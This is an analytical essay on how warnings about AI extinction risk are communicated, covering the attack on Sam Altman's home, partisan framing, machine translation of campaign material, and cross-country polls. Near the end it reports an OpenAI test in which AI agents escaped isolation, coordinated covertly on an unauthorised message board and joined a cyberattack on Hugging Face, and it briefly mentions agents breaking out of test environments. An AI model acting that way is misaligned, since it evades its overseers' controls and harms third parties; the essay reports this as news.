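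He almost certainly feared extinction from AI. A journalist from Longview Investigations had interviewed him about it in January. He wrote essays with titles like "A eulogy for man" and recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to his Instagram followers, according to The Spectator. He also posted on the public chat servers of two campaign groups, PauseAI and Stop AI.

OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric and said that spreading such ideas has "consequences" (Fortune, 2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read the suspect's posts and saw "a long radicalization process", NonZero Newsletter reported. She accepts that campaigners don't call for violence, but thinks anxious young people can become radicalised without such a call.

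The companies' leaders have issued much the same warnings. Gizmodo replied to Lehane that AI executives had long told the public how dangerous their technology was, partly to sell it. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction. After the attack, he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", but he also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI are justified (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*).

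#### What the reading can explain

The fact that he read a text doesn't show that it caused the attack. The book can't have started his interest in the subject, because he joined PauseAI's server about two years before the attack and the book came out only seven months before it. The book might still have made his fear worse, but so might any of the hundreds of other things he must have read.

People who are psychotic often build their delusions out of whatever is around them, so warnings about AI may have influenced whom he attacked but not whether he attacked anybody. Or months of believing that everyone would soon die may have helped to make him ill, in which case the warnings mattered a great deal. A psychiatrist who knew when his symptoms began, and what he believed before that, could say more than strangers who have read his posts.

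Such attacks are rare, which is only weak evidence that the warnings don't cause them. Millions of people have seen the same warnings and attacked no one, so the warnings are clearly not enough to make a typical reader violent. But a message that pushes one reader in ten million towards violence will still produce an attack if enough people see it.

People have also committed violence over AI for other reasons. About a week earlier, an armed person attacked the home of an Indianapolis politician who had supported a local data centre. If alarming messages are to blame for violence, campaigners who talk about electricity bills also have to worry about causing it.

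Tech Policy Press published an argument for less apocalyptic language that cited Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who justified nearly 20 years of bombings by the disaster he expected from technology. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, is wary of treating groups that want regulation like those that want to destroy technology. Lubrano also thinks that ignoring people's concerns breeds resentment, and gives the Luddites as an example.

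#### How the groups responded

The campaign groups immediately condemned the attack. Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) calls it "despicable and utterly indefensible". In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) added that violence is ineffective as well as immoral. The campaigners' own argument supports his point about effectiveness, because if any company that builds superintelligence would kill everyone, killing the head of one company leaves the danger in place and makes a treaty harder to get.

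PauseAI said that the suspect had posted 34 messages on its server, about one every three weeks, and had never attended an event or held any role. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one that was ambiguous. When he asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, he got a firm yes and stopped posting there.

PauseAI forbids all violence and law-breaking, while Stop AI commits itself to nonviolence but has used civil disobedience. Stop AI's founders had left PauseAI over this difference. One founder is a more troubling case than the suspect in the Altman attack, because he helped run a group. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that he was threatening to murder people at its offices. By then he had allegedly assaulted a colleague in a dispute in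 which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI removed him.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) also defends the group by arguing that frightened people will look for something to do, and that without peaceful movements they would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". This fits the research on fear, but the attack is weak support for it. The suspect had found two peaceful groups, and his lawyer says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures. He also may not have been acting alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking for a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

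### Party politics

David Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" is part of a wider effort to make extinction warnings look partisan and self-interested. Political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump accuse "doomers" of holding America back and of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. One fact in their favour is that some of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic.

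Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticises the company, denies that campaigners raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he thinks many risk being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. Campaigners' ties affect whom people trust, as the dispute over who booked Jacob Coxon's interviews showed, though they have no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone. Campaigners would probably lose less trust by disclosing such ties themselves than by letting opponents find them.

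American opinion has split, at least by ideology, but in YouGov's polls almost all of the change since 2023 came from liberals growing more worried. If Sacks and his allies had turned conservatives against the warning, conservatives would probably have become clearly less worried. They haven't, though the attacks may have kept their worry from rising.

The split is also much smaller on policy. In the Data for Progress poll, Republicans supported the Sanders and Casar bill almost as much as likely voters overall. The split on policy may grow, because the president calls the danger a hoax, Democrats campaigned on AI and won, and voters often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from their party's leaders. A Republican who hears about extinction mainly from Democrats has a new reason to doubt the risk.

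### Crying wolf

When a warning includes a date, the public can see if it turns out to be wrong. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. The scenario describes one way things could go, but people who know only the title may take it as a prediction and decide it was wrong if nothing dramatic has happened by the end of 2027.

False alarms seem to make people careless. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in places where more of the earlier warnings had been false. A typical difference in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. The comparison with AI is loose because people in those places hear many warnings about the same kind of event, but campaigners who announce an emergency every year should probably worry about a similar effect.

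How much credibility a forecaster should lose depends on how confident the forecast was. Suppose you give a forecaster and a sceptic each a 50% chance of being right. The sceptic puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 0.1%. Ten years then pass without extinction.

| Forecaster's chance of extinction within ten years | Your confidence in the forecaster afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
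| 50% | 33% |
| 99% | 1% |

In the first row, the forecaster gave survival a 90% chance and the sceptic gave it 99.9%, so the forecaster's share is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999), or 47%. Evan Hubinger's estimate was above 10%, so if it was close to that, ten safe years should hardly count against him. But if his view is shortened to "Anthropic researcher says AI will kill us all within ten years", the public will judge him by something like the bottom row, and he will lose credibility for a prediction he didn't make.

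Forecasts of extinction also can't be publicly confirmed, because nobody would survive to confirm them, so their public record can only get worse. And if a warning helps prevent a disaster, people may conclude that it was wrong. Programmers spent years fixing date errors in computers before the year 2000, little went wrong, and many people decided that the danger had been a myth. Campaigners can partly avoid this problem by predicting events that would happen before extinction. For example, someone who said in 2024 that AI agents would soon break out of their test environments has since been publicly proved right.

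Campaigners may also take their dates for future AI advances from the AI companies. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* accuses the companies of overselling their progress and says that people who fear AI are especially likely to believe this publicity and despair. AI has since advanced faster than the post's author expected in early 2025, so the companies' optimism was more accurate than it seemed. But the companies still have a reason to exaggerate, and campaigners who repeat their forecasts will share the blame if progress stalls.

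### In defence of short messages

Successful public campaigns have always simplified. "Smoking kills" leaves out that many smokers die of something else. Since 1947, American atomic scientists have used the Doomsday Clock to show how close they think the world is to catastrophe, reducing a committee's judgement to minutes before midnight. Few people would call either dishonest, because the short version is close enough to the truth and anyone who wants the details can find them.

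A short warning about AI should claim no more than the evidence supports. "AI could cause human extinction" is defensible, since many researchers think so, while "AI will kill us all" presents one side of a dispute as fact. "Smoking kills" can be blunt because doctors have counted the deaths, but there is no such count for human extinction, so the word "could" matters more in a warning about AI.

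A short message should also lead people to a fuller explanation. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, commenting on *The Sorry State*, said his group's research had found a clear link between the length of an item and its effect, which suggests that a post does most of its good by getting people to read or watch something longer. Spartz's title leads straight to a full video but misleads anyone who doesn't click. A shoggoth drawing posted without explanation gives people nothing further to open, unlike the same drawing on AISafety.info, where an answer is a click away. Campaigners could fairly easily measure and report how many of the people who see a post go on to open the longer version.

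## How messages are translated and pass between languages

A short warning can lead people to a fuller explanation only if they can read both, and most campaign material is in English. Some groups translate their own websites, while publishers, journalists and volunteers translate whatever interests them. Since spring 2026, X has also translated posts automatically, without readers having to ask.

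### PauseAI's website

PauseAI uses language models to translate its website. The group calls this localisation, because the models are also supposed to adapt the text to local conventions. PauseAI's *Localization (L10n) Developer Guide*, from mid-2025, sets out how it works:

1. Somebody edits a page in English and submits the change for approval.
2. The submission starts a program that sends the new text to a language model and asks for a version in each of the site's other languages.
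3. The program saves the results in a separate online store, which has a folder of pages for each language and a file for short texts.
4. Whoever made the change can look at the translated pages on a preview site before the change goes live.
5. When the program next builds the site, it reuses the stored pages and only goes back to the model for text that has changed.

PauseAI does not require anyone to check the translations. In its instructions for contributors, it only suggests that people who change prominent text "consider inspecting" the localised versions too. Contributors update the text of menus and page footers themselves. But someone who only reads English can check a German page for little more than missing paragraphs, and won't notice if the German word used for "pause" suggests a short break from work.

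This is still a sensible system for a group that could hardly pay a translator for every edit. The store keeps a full history, so a German volunteer who finds a mistake can see when it appeared and correct it. A developer can also have a single page retranslated. This carries a small risk, because a language model may word the same page differently each time, and readers may find a new term for something they already knew by another name.

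When PauseAI published the guide, the main version of its site was still available only in English, and contributors had to use a separate preview version to get new translations.

Spanish-speaking volunteers run their own site, PauseAI.es, from a separate copy of the code. The site is in Spanish by default, and the volunteers keep its translations in their own project. Their copy fetches newer translations from PauseAI's shared store only when someone runs a special command.

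The volunteers don't explain in their instructions why they work this way. The most likely reason is that it gives them control over their pages. An edit to the English site can't automatically change a Spanish page, and the volunteers can decide which translations they want before they publish. They also didn't have to wait for the main site to offer other languages. The drawback is that their pages can become outdated. If PauseAI changed its main demand, Spanish readers would see the old one until a volunteer updated the page.

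### Books, videos and news

A book takes much longer to translate, but a professional has time to think about each term and can add a footnote. When publishers in other countries translated Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, they kept the main title but often changed the subtitle:

| Edition | Year | Subtitle, translated literally |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2014 | Paths, Dangers, Strategies |
| German | 2014 | Scenarios of a Coming Revolution |
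| Chinese | 2015 | Roadmap, Dangers and Response Strategies |
| Spanish | 2016 | Paths, Dangers, Strategies |
| Japanese | 2017 | Transcendent AI and the Fate of Humankind |

The German subtitle could belong to a book about business, while the Japanese one is much closer to a warning of extinction than Bostrom's original. People who see only the cover therefore get a different message in each country, even if the book itself is translated perfectly.

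Campaigners have also translated shorter introductions. The Future of Life Institute's early web page on the benefits and risks of AI had versions in Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean and Russian.

Volunteers once did much of the translation for videos. Until September 2020, viewers could write subtitles for other people's YouTube videos if the creator allowed it. YouTube then ended the feature, and in December 2024 it began to offer automatic dubbing to hundreds of thousands of channels that publish informational videos. At first the tool could dub English videos into eight languages, including Hindi, Japanese and Spanish. It could dub videos in those languages only into English, so a Hindi video about AI could not be dubbed into Japanese.

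News passes between languages faster, because journalists and bloggers don't wait for permission. The Chinese government blocks X, so most people in mainland China couldn't read Jacob Coxon's resignation thread there. But they could read about it in 尹 (Yin, 2026), *Anthropic研究员因担心AGI失控而辞职* ("Anthropic researcher resigns over fears that AGI will go out of control"). The article was first posted on the messaging app WeChat and was on a Chinese technology site before 3 a.m. California time, only hours after Coxon posted his thread.

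Yin did several things that translation software wouldn't. The article explains who Coxon is and why he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and combines parts of the thread with quotations from a newspaper interview. Coxon said in the interview that it was crazy that this was happening on a few engineers' MacBooks in San Francisco, and not in a desert bunker like the Manhattan Project. Yin adds a paragraph on how the army and government supervised the building of the atomic bomb, for readers who might not understand the comparison.

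People also make mistakes. The text of the article correctly reports Coxon's fear of a loss of control by the end of this decade, but the headline reads "possibly causing human extinction within ten years", which puts the deadline about six years later. This is an easy mistake because the Chinese for "decade" is "ten years", although the headline writer may have been thinking of Evan Hubinger's ten-year estimate. A reader who used the headline to check Coxon's prediction would judge it by the wrong date.

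### X's automatic translation

X started replacing Google Translate with Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in June 2025, according to Social Media Today. The site reported that the change annoyed many users at first, partly because Grok's translation replaced the original text instead of appearing underneath it, as translations had before.

Readers on X used to have to request translations. In late March 2026, X began automatically translating posts between Japanese and English, and on 7 April it extended automatic translation to all users worldwide, according to Asia Business Daily's *Rebuilding the Tower of Babel*. X also shows people posts from accounts they don't follow, written in languages they can't read. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, called the launch the largest cultural exchange in history. Users can turn automatic translation off, but only for one language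 at a time, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

Before X used Grok to translate posts automatically, an English post mostly reached Japanese readers when a bilingual person thought it was worth translating. A campaign volunteer would have chosen the clearest posts, cut jokes that readers wouldn't understand and explained unfamiliar names. Now X's recommendation system selects posts that people are likely to respond to, and Grok translates them all, including insulting ones.

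The volunteer could also wait. In 2018 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that effective altruists shouldn't rush to translate their ideas, because a bad first impression in a new language is hard to undo. This is similar to the worry about memes that baffle strangers. People who post in English on X can no longer follow Todd's advice.

Campaigners gain something in return. Even without staff in Asia, PauseAI can now have its posts appear in Japanese or Korean feeds for free.

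#### What happened in Japan

One of the first big successes was a Japanese manga artist's drawing, posted on 26 March, of American service members getting excited about bacon at a grill restaurant in the port city of Sasebo. The post got about 24 million views, and former service members replied with their own memories of Japan, according to Unseen Japan's *Japanese Social Media Auto-Translation*. In the other direction, an American's post about southern-style barbecue went viral in Japan. A senior US diplomat, Sarah Rogers, welcomed the exchanges as a sign of how close the two countries are (Jiji Press, *U.S. Welcomes Growing Exchanges with Japan via X*).

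Everyone understands a picture of happy people with food, so it would have worked even if Grok had translated the caption badly. Campaigners shouldn't expect the same of a warning about AI.

Things went worse in October, during protests and riots in France. *Why French and Japanese X Users Declared War On Each Other* (Allen, 2026) describes how Japanese users began to hold up France's immigration policy as a warning for Japan. French speakers replied, and the two sides were soon trading insults about the Second World War. One French speaker called the Japanese "just Nazis" apart from their manga and food, in a post that got more than 106,000 likes. Another post in French, a joke about the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima, got more than 324,000, about four times as many as the bacon drawing.

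These counts don't show how much of the quarrel was due to translation. Many of the likes on a French insult presumably came from French speakers, who didn't need a translation. A fabricated image of masked men robbing an elderly French couple also reached Japan during the riots, but a Japanese account with nearly 200,000 followers had posted it with its own Japanese caption, so it reached Japanese readers through a person rather than automatic translation. It's more likely that translation kept the argument going, because each side could read the other's replies immediately.

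Kanon Aoki, a former television presenter, complained in April that a tiny minority of hostile Japanese posts was turning foreigners against Japanese people in general, according to Al Bawaba's *X accused of ruining Japan's reputation by former TV presenter* (2026). By July, Chinese state media were using such posts for political purposes, and People's Daily Online's *X's auto-translation feature exposes Japan's wartime denialism to the world* (2026) presented them as proof that Japan denies its wartime atrocities.

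AI campaigners have a similar problem. Thousands of people post about extinction, and some of them are furious with AI executives. A Brazilian or Korean who has never heard of PauseAI could see one of the angriest posts first, and an opponent anywhere can now easily find others like it.

#### Mistakes that look fine

Ryosei Akazawa, Japan's trade minister, posted in October about meeting Tarique Rahman, the prime minister of Bangladesh. X's English translation instead named Sheikh Hasina, whom an uprising had driven out of office in 2024. Akazawa said this had happened to him three times. In another case, the translation changed his talks with Kuwait's oil minister to talks with Qatar's energy minister (bdnews24.com, *Japan minister blames X translation tool for naming Hasina instead of Tarique* (2026)).

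These errors are harder to catch than clumsy grammar because the sentences read well. The manga and novel writer Yuu Kamiya, who speaks Japanese and Portuguese, complained in July that X's tool "arbitrarily paraphrases and displays things that were never written". Unseen Japan gives the example of a visual novel whose title was translated as that of a different series. The old "Translate post" button reminded people that they were about to read a machine translation, but now many won't realise they are reading a translation.

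The problem is worse with Japanese, because writers often leave out the subject or object of a sentence. "Finally did it" might be about the writer or somebody else, and Grok has to fill in the missing word. In a warning about AI, the obvious risks are errors in names, dates and hedges. If the tool can mix up two prime ministers, it can presumably mix up Anthropic and OpenAI. If it drops a "might", a researcher who said that AI might kill everyone will appear to predict that it will.

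#### Did warnings about AI spread this way?

Nobody seems to have shown that posts about extinction from AI reached readers in other languages through X's automatic translation. No published report traces Coxon's thread, or any other such post, through it, and the view counts don't separate people who read the original from people who read a translation.

Translation plausibly helped Coxon's resignation post reach more people. X turned on translation worldwide in April 2026, so it was available for Coxon's post in September but not for Jan Leike's in 2024 or Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026. The three resignations therefore differed in a way unrelated to what they wrote. But translation can't directly account for most of the gap in views. Even if half of Coxon's 169 million views came from people who read a translation, the other 84.5 million would still be about 14 times as many as Leike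 got.

X could settle the question by publishing view counts by language. Campaigners can get a rough idea from the languages people reply in, although people who reply aren't typical readers.

Even a well-translated post may not give foreign readers anything to do. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon didn't tell people what to do about the danger. A campaign post that says "call your senator" does tell them, but the instruction is useless in Denmark, which has no senate. Localising the post, rather than only translating it, would replace the senator with a member of the Danish parliament and link to a form in Danish.

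### Why readers trust a translation

The best research on how people respond to translation on social media is about Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform also known as RedNote. In January 2025, millions of Americans joined it because they expected the US government to ban TikTok. Within days, Xiaohongshu added a translation tool based on language models. In *Machine Translation in the Wild*, Sui He (2026) analysed 6,723 comments under the 11 official posts that promoted the tool.

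Two language models sorted the comments, and the study used only the 4,519 on which they agreed. Of the 3,045 that expressed an opinion, 78% were positive and 18% negative. People liked translated posts and comments best and translated private messages least, partly because they had trouble finding the button. The comments appeared under the company's own adverts in the first days, so they probably overstate how happy users were.

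People tested the tool with Morse code, internet abbreviations, rows of black and white circles, and a string of numbers that is computer code for "I LOVE YOU". They were delighted when it got these right. Hardly anyone tried an ordinary conversation or a complicated sentence.

Users who type a coded message already know what it says, so they can tell whether the tool decodes it correctly, but they can't check its translation of a paragraph in a language they don't speak. Sui He worries that people who have watched the tool decode a message will assume it handles everyday language just as well and trust it blindly. The study didn't test this, but it cites a 2025 experiment by Qiu and Pym in which language learners trusted mistranslated subtitles over their own understanding.

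If anything, readers on X have less reason to be suspicious of a translation, because they see it without pressing a button. Someone who reads a fluent Japanese post about an AI escaping from its test environment can't easily tell whether the English original said "escaped", "was released" or "could escape".

### Terms with no exact match

Some problems would remain even if translation software made no mistakes. English speakers distinguish between safety (preventing accidents) and security (protecting against attackers), but the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) and the Spanish *seguridad* cover both. Translators of Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology often add a note explaining that they had to choose between the two English words.

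In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Many people who worry about extinction saw this as a change of priorities. In Spanish, the natural translation of both names is *Instituto de Seguridad de la IA*, so a newspaper in Madrid would have to explain why the change mattered to them. The Chinese word *anquan* also covers both safety and security. A Chinese official who promises AI *anquan* may mean that AI shouldn't escape human control, that hackers shouldn't steal data, or that chatbots shouldn't threaten national security. An English translator who writes "safety" each time can make the official sound like an ally of the campaigners.

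A campaigner writing in Chinese or Spanish can avoid vagueness by naming the danger. In Chinese, for example, "AI that people can no longer switch off" is clearer than "AI *anquan*", which can mean either "AI safety" or "AI security".

"Alignment" is a technical term even in English, and translators have handled it differently in each language. Yin uses the standard Chinese term, *duiqi* (对齐), in Coxon's complaint about taking shortcuts on alignment. The word normally means to line things up, like the edge of a text. It is also office jargon for getting colleagues to agree, and people make fun of managers who overuse it. The Chinese edition of Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out in 2023 under the title *人机对齐*, "human–machine alignment", which specifies what is being aligned.

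Japanese borrows the English word "alignment" as *araimento* (アライメント), which many drivers know from wheel adjustment. In Spanish, *alineación* also means a football team's lineup. Neither is a bad translation, but each needs the same sentence of explanation as the English word.

"Loss of control" changes more subtly in translation. In English, people lose control of the AI. The usual Chinese term, *shikong* (失控), which appears in Yin's headline, describes the AI itself as out of control, like a skidding car. Because a skid is sudden and obvious, the term makes it harder to picture the gradual loss of control that campaigners also fear, in which the AI appears to work well.

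### One slogan in three languages

A simple way to check a translation is to have someone who hasn't seen the original translate it back. The table shows plain translations of "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", each translated back word for word. The translations aren't necessarily the titles of published editions.

| Language | Translation | Word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Si alguien la construye, todos moriremos. | If someone it (feminine) builds, all we-will-die. |
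| Chinese | 只要有人造出来，所有人都会死。 | As-long-as there-is person make-out, all people all will die. |
| Japanese | 誰かが作れば、みんな死ぬ。 | Someone if-makes, everyone dies. |

All three translations keep the condition, which is the most important part. The Spanish translator has to know what "it" refers to. *La* fits superintelligence, which is feminine in Spanish, while *lo* would leave the reference vague. *Moriremos* includes the speaker and the reader, whereas the English "everyone dies" could almost be about other people.

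The Chinese and Japanese versions have no "it", since both languages can drop the object. That works on a poster with a picture of a computer, but without the picture a passer-by might wonder what nobody is supposed to make. *Minna*, the Japanese word for "everyone", often means everyone in a particular group, so a careful translator might instead write *jinrui*, "humankind", which is clearer but sounds more like a textbook.

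Someone who knows the campaign can weigh these choices in a few minutes. Translation software also selects between the options, but the person who wrote the message never sees the result.

### Jokes and pictures

Memes are the hardest to translate because so much of their meaning is unstated. A 2025 study of Xiaohongshu by Yuan and colleagues, which Sui He cites, found that the platform's translation tool helped people follow a conversation but translated humour, memes and metaphors poorly. The words of a meme are also often part of the picture, so a tool that translates only the text of the post will leave them in English.

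A film reference can be translated accurately and still be misunderstood. Skynet, the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, is called *Tianwang* (天网), "heaven's net", in Chinese. The Chinese police's network of surveillance cameras has the same name, which also recalls an old saying that heaven's net lets no wrongdoer escape. When an American jokes that a company has "built Skynet", meaning a machine that will kill us, a Chinese reader may well think of cameras and criminals instead.

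"P(doom)" causes a different difficulty. A translator has to choose between "probability of extinction" and "probability of catastrophe", and sometimes the speaker hasn't decided.

The reference behind an obscure joke can be more familiar abroad. Lovecraft's monsters have many fans in Japan, largely because of the role-playing game *Call of Cthulhu*, so some Japanese readers may recognise a shoggoth more readily than the average American. They would still need an explanation of how it relates to chatbots.

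Fans of Japanese animation and of online streamers solved much of this translation problem long ago. Unseen Japan reports that volunteers subtitle clips, explain the jokes and rewrite puns to work in the new language, and that studios sometimes hire experienced volunteers. Campaigners could adapt memes in the same way by asking a native speaker to write a new joke about the same danger.

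## How reception differs between language communities

Nearly all the evidence on how people around the world see AI is broken down by country rather than by language. When pollsters find that Spaniards are calmer about AI than Britons, the cause could be language, but it could also be wages, trust in government, news coverage or political debate about AI. Spanish speakers also live in about twenty countries, so a result from Spain may not hold in Mexico.

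### American and Dutch audiences in 2022

Only one study seems to have tested warnings about extinction on audiences in two countries, partly in their own languages. It is now mostly of historical interest. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory collected the answers in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out. According to Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, she ran ten surveys of 50 people each, all Americans or Dutch people from Prolific. Everyone in a survey saw the same item:

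- three surveys used English videos, with Elon Musk, the YouTuber PewDiePie, and a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's fears;
- four used English articles, from CNBC, Salon, Vox and the Washington Post;
- three used Dutch articles, one from the newspaper AD about a former Google executive's warning and two from the newspaper Trouw, including a call for a more ambitious digital policy in The Hague.

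Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it, both before and after seeing an item. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Across the ten surveys, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up. This share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item.

At the start, only about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch listed AI when asked about extinction, although a reader of *Paper Summary* had assumed that films like *The Terminator* would have put the idea in most people's heads. The four-point gap between the countries probably isn't meaningful. If the Dutch participants were the ones who got the Dutch articles, there were only 150 of them, so the gap could easily be chance.

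The study had no control group, and people gave their second answer immediately after the item. One reader also noticed that people whose estimates fell were counted as "no effect", so if answers had changed at random, a good share of people would still have counted as successes. The rise in the average doesn't have this flaw.

It is hard to learn much about language from the results, because the American and Dutch audiences got different material. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did, and all the videos were in English. If the Americans saw three videos and four articles while the Dutch saw only articles, the American average would have risen about two points more (3/7 of 4.8), even with no difference in how the two audiences respond to the same material.

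The choice of article matters at least as much. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, a follow-up in April 2023, surveyed 350 Americans. One group read an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky in Time and raised their estimates by 11 points on average, while another group read a Time essay by two different writers and raised theirs by about 4. Since the effect varies this much within one magazine, we can't infer much about the effect of language from a difference between a Dutch newspaper and an American one.

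Baseline awareness has also risen. Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to list causes of human extinction, and the share naming AI had risen from 7% to 34% by 2026, according to its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The group calls its method rough and doesn't think the 34% means much alone, but the rise is too large to ignore. The surveys cover only Americans fluent in English.

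### General worry and fear of extinction

The larger polls mostly ask whether people like AI or worry about it in general. In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of Americans and four European publics, only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues give that figure for all five countries combined, so it can't show how Poles differ from Germans.

They also report that men and richer people were more optimistic, while women and people on low incomes worried more. But people in poorer countries are often keener on AI than people in rich ones, so income can't explain national differences in any simple way.

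Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, as well as an American sample. Adults in the United States, Italy, Australia and Brazil were the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, Futurism reported, and no more than 30% of adults in any country were mainly excited. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Pew interviewed people by phone in some countries and face to face in others, including Brazil and India, which may have affected how frankly they answered.

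A YouGov poll of nine countries in August 2025 comes closest to a comparison of language groups. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compares Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States with Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain:

| | English-speaking countries | Western European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Expect more drawbacks than benefits | 31–36% | 14–27% |
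| Workers worried about their future career | 33–36% | 21–28% |
| The same, aged 18 to 29 | 40–49% | 23–38% |

The ranges don't overlap, but people in these four countries share much more than English. They watch many of the same films and read about the same American companies, and American writers' complaints about AI reach Britain without translation. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a political difference as well. In another nine-country survey, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI already harmed society, against 35% in continental Europe, and left-wing hostility to AI was mainly American and British. That fits the rise in worry among American liberals, and it could happen even if people in all these countries understood the words the same way.

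Italy's results are a good reason to treat such rankings with caution. Italians were among the most worried people in Pew's survey, but they were in the calmer group in YouGov's, where on balance they thought AI had been slightly good for job security. The polls were a few months apart. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, while YouGov asked about benefits and drawbacks, so a cautious person who expects AI to be useful could easily seem pessimistic in Pew's poll and optimistic in YouGov's.

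The countries look much more alike on extinction. Across YouGov's nine countries, 9% to 16% of people picked AI as one of the three most likely causes of human extinction, while 53% to 65% picked nuclear war. Sampling error could account for part of the seven-point range for AI. Spaniards and Britons disagree a good deal about whether AI is a good thing, but few in either country ranked it among the top three extinction risks. A campaigner therefore can't infer from a country being "worried about AI" that people there expect extinction.

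All of these polls were taken before the warnings and escapes of summer 2026. A newer poll, by the British research firm Public First (no relation to the American campaign group Public First Action), covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, according to GZERO Media (2026). AI ranked much lower in Seismic's poll a year earlier, but the two firms surveyed different countries and asked about different periods, so it isn't clear how much opinion changed.

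### Chinese readers

Chinese respondents are among the most enthusiastic about AI in international polls. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 80% agreed that products and services using AI excited them and 15% disagreed. Among Americans, 34% agreed and 55% disagreed. Ipsos interviews people online, and its Chinese samples are more urban, educated and prosperous than the country's population as a whole. Some people may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. The question was about products and services, so someone who loves a translation app but fears superintelligence would have agreed too.

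Several prominent Chinese scientists fear that AI could cause human extinction, or at least think governments should act as if it were possible. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. In March 2024 Zhang, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers met Western colleagues in Beijing and agreed on "red lines", including that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

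In November 2026 a similar warning appeared in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, said that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post from the same month, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

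Sheehan compares wording, and strong words in a party journal don't prove that policy will change. An essay on global governance may also be meant partly for foreign governments. Still, China doesn't fit well with PauseAI's theory that politicians believe the warning but wait for voters to demand action. There, the warning went from scientists to an official journal while the public, judging by polls, stayed enthusiastic about AI.

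Chinese journalists covered Jacob Coxon's resignation quickly and in detail. The technology site IT之家's *有OpenAI背景的Anthropic预训练研究员辞职，警告两公司正拿人类生命赌博* (2026) closely translates Coxon's accusations and Evan Hubinger's reply. Like the original, it presents the estimate of more than 10% as Hubinger's own. The Korea Times ran AFP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) in English, so no translation was involved, but its list of key facts wrongly attributed the estimate to Anthropic.

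Other Chinese articles focus on why nobody stops racing. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注* (2026) presents the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Each company fears that if it slows down, a less careful rival will take the lead. The article gives Anthropic's change of safety policy as an example. In 2023 the company promised to pause training if the risk became too high, but since February 2026 it has promised to delay only if it is in the lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant.

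A week after the resignation, *27岁天才，突然辞职* (2026), in the state-run news magazine 中国新闻周刊, described the summer's incidents in more detail. In OpenAI's July test, about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from each other found an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The magazine adds that the agents already had orders to carry out cyberattacks and that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. It also cites Yoshua Bengio's reminder that saying a model "tries" to do something is shorthand and doesn't imply human intentions.

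That is more careful than much of what Americans read about the same events. But it is mainly a story about two American companies, and a Chinese reader might conclude that Americans should slow down while China needn't. 尹 mentions that new Chinese competitors were part of the pressure Coxon described. Nobody seems to have asked Chinese readers what they concluded from any of it.

### Japanese and Korean coverage

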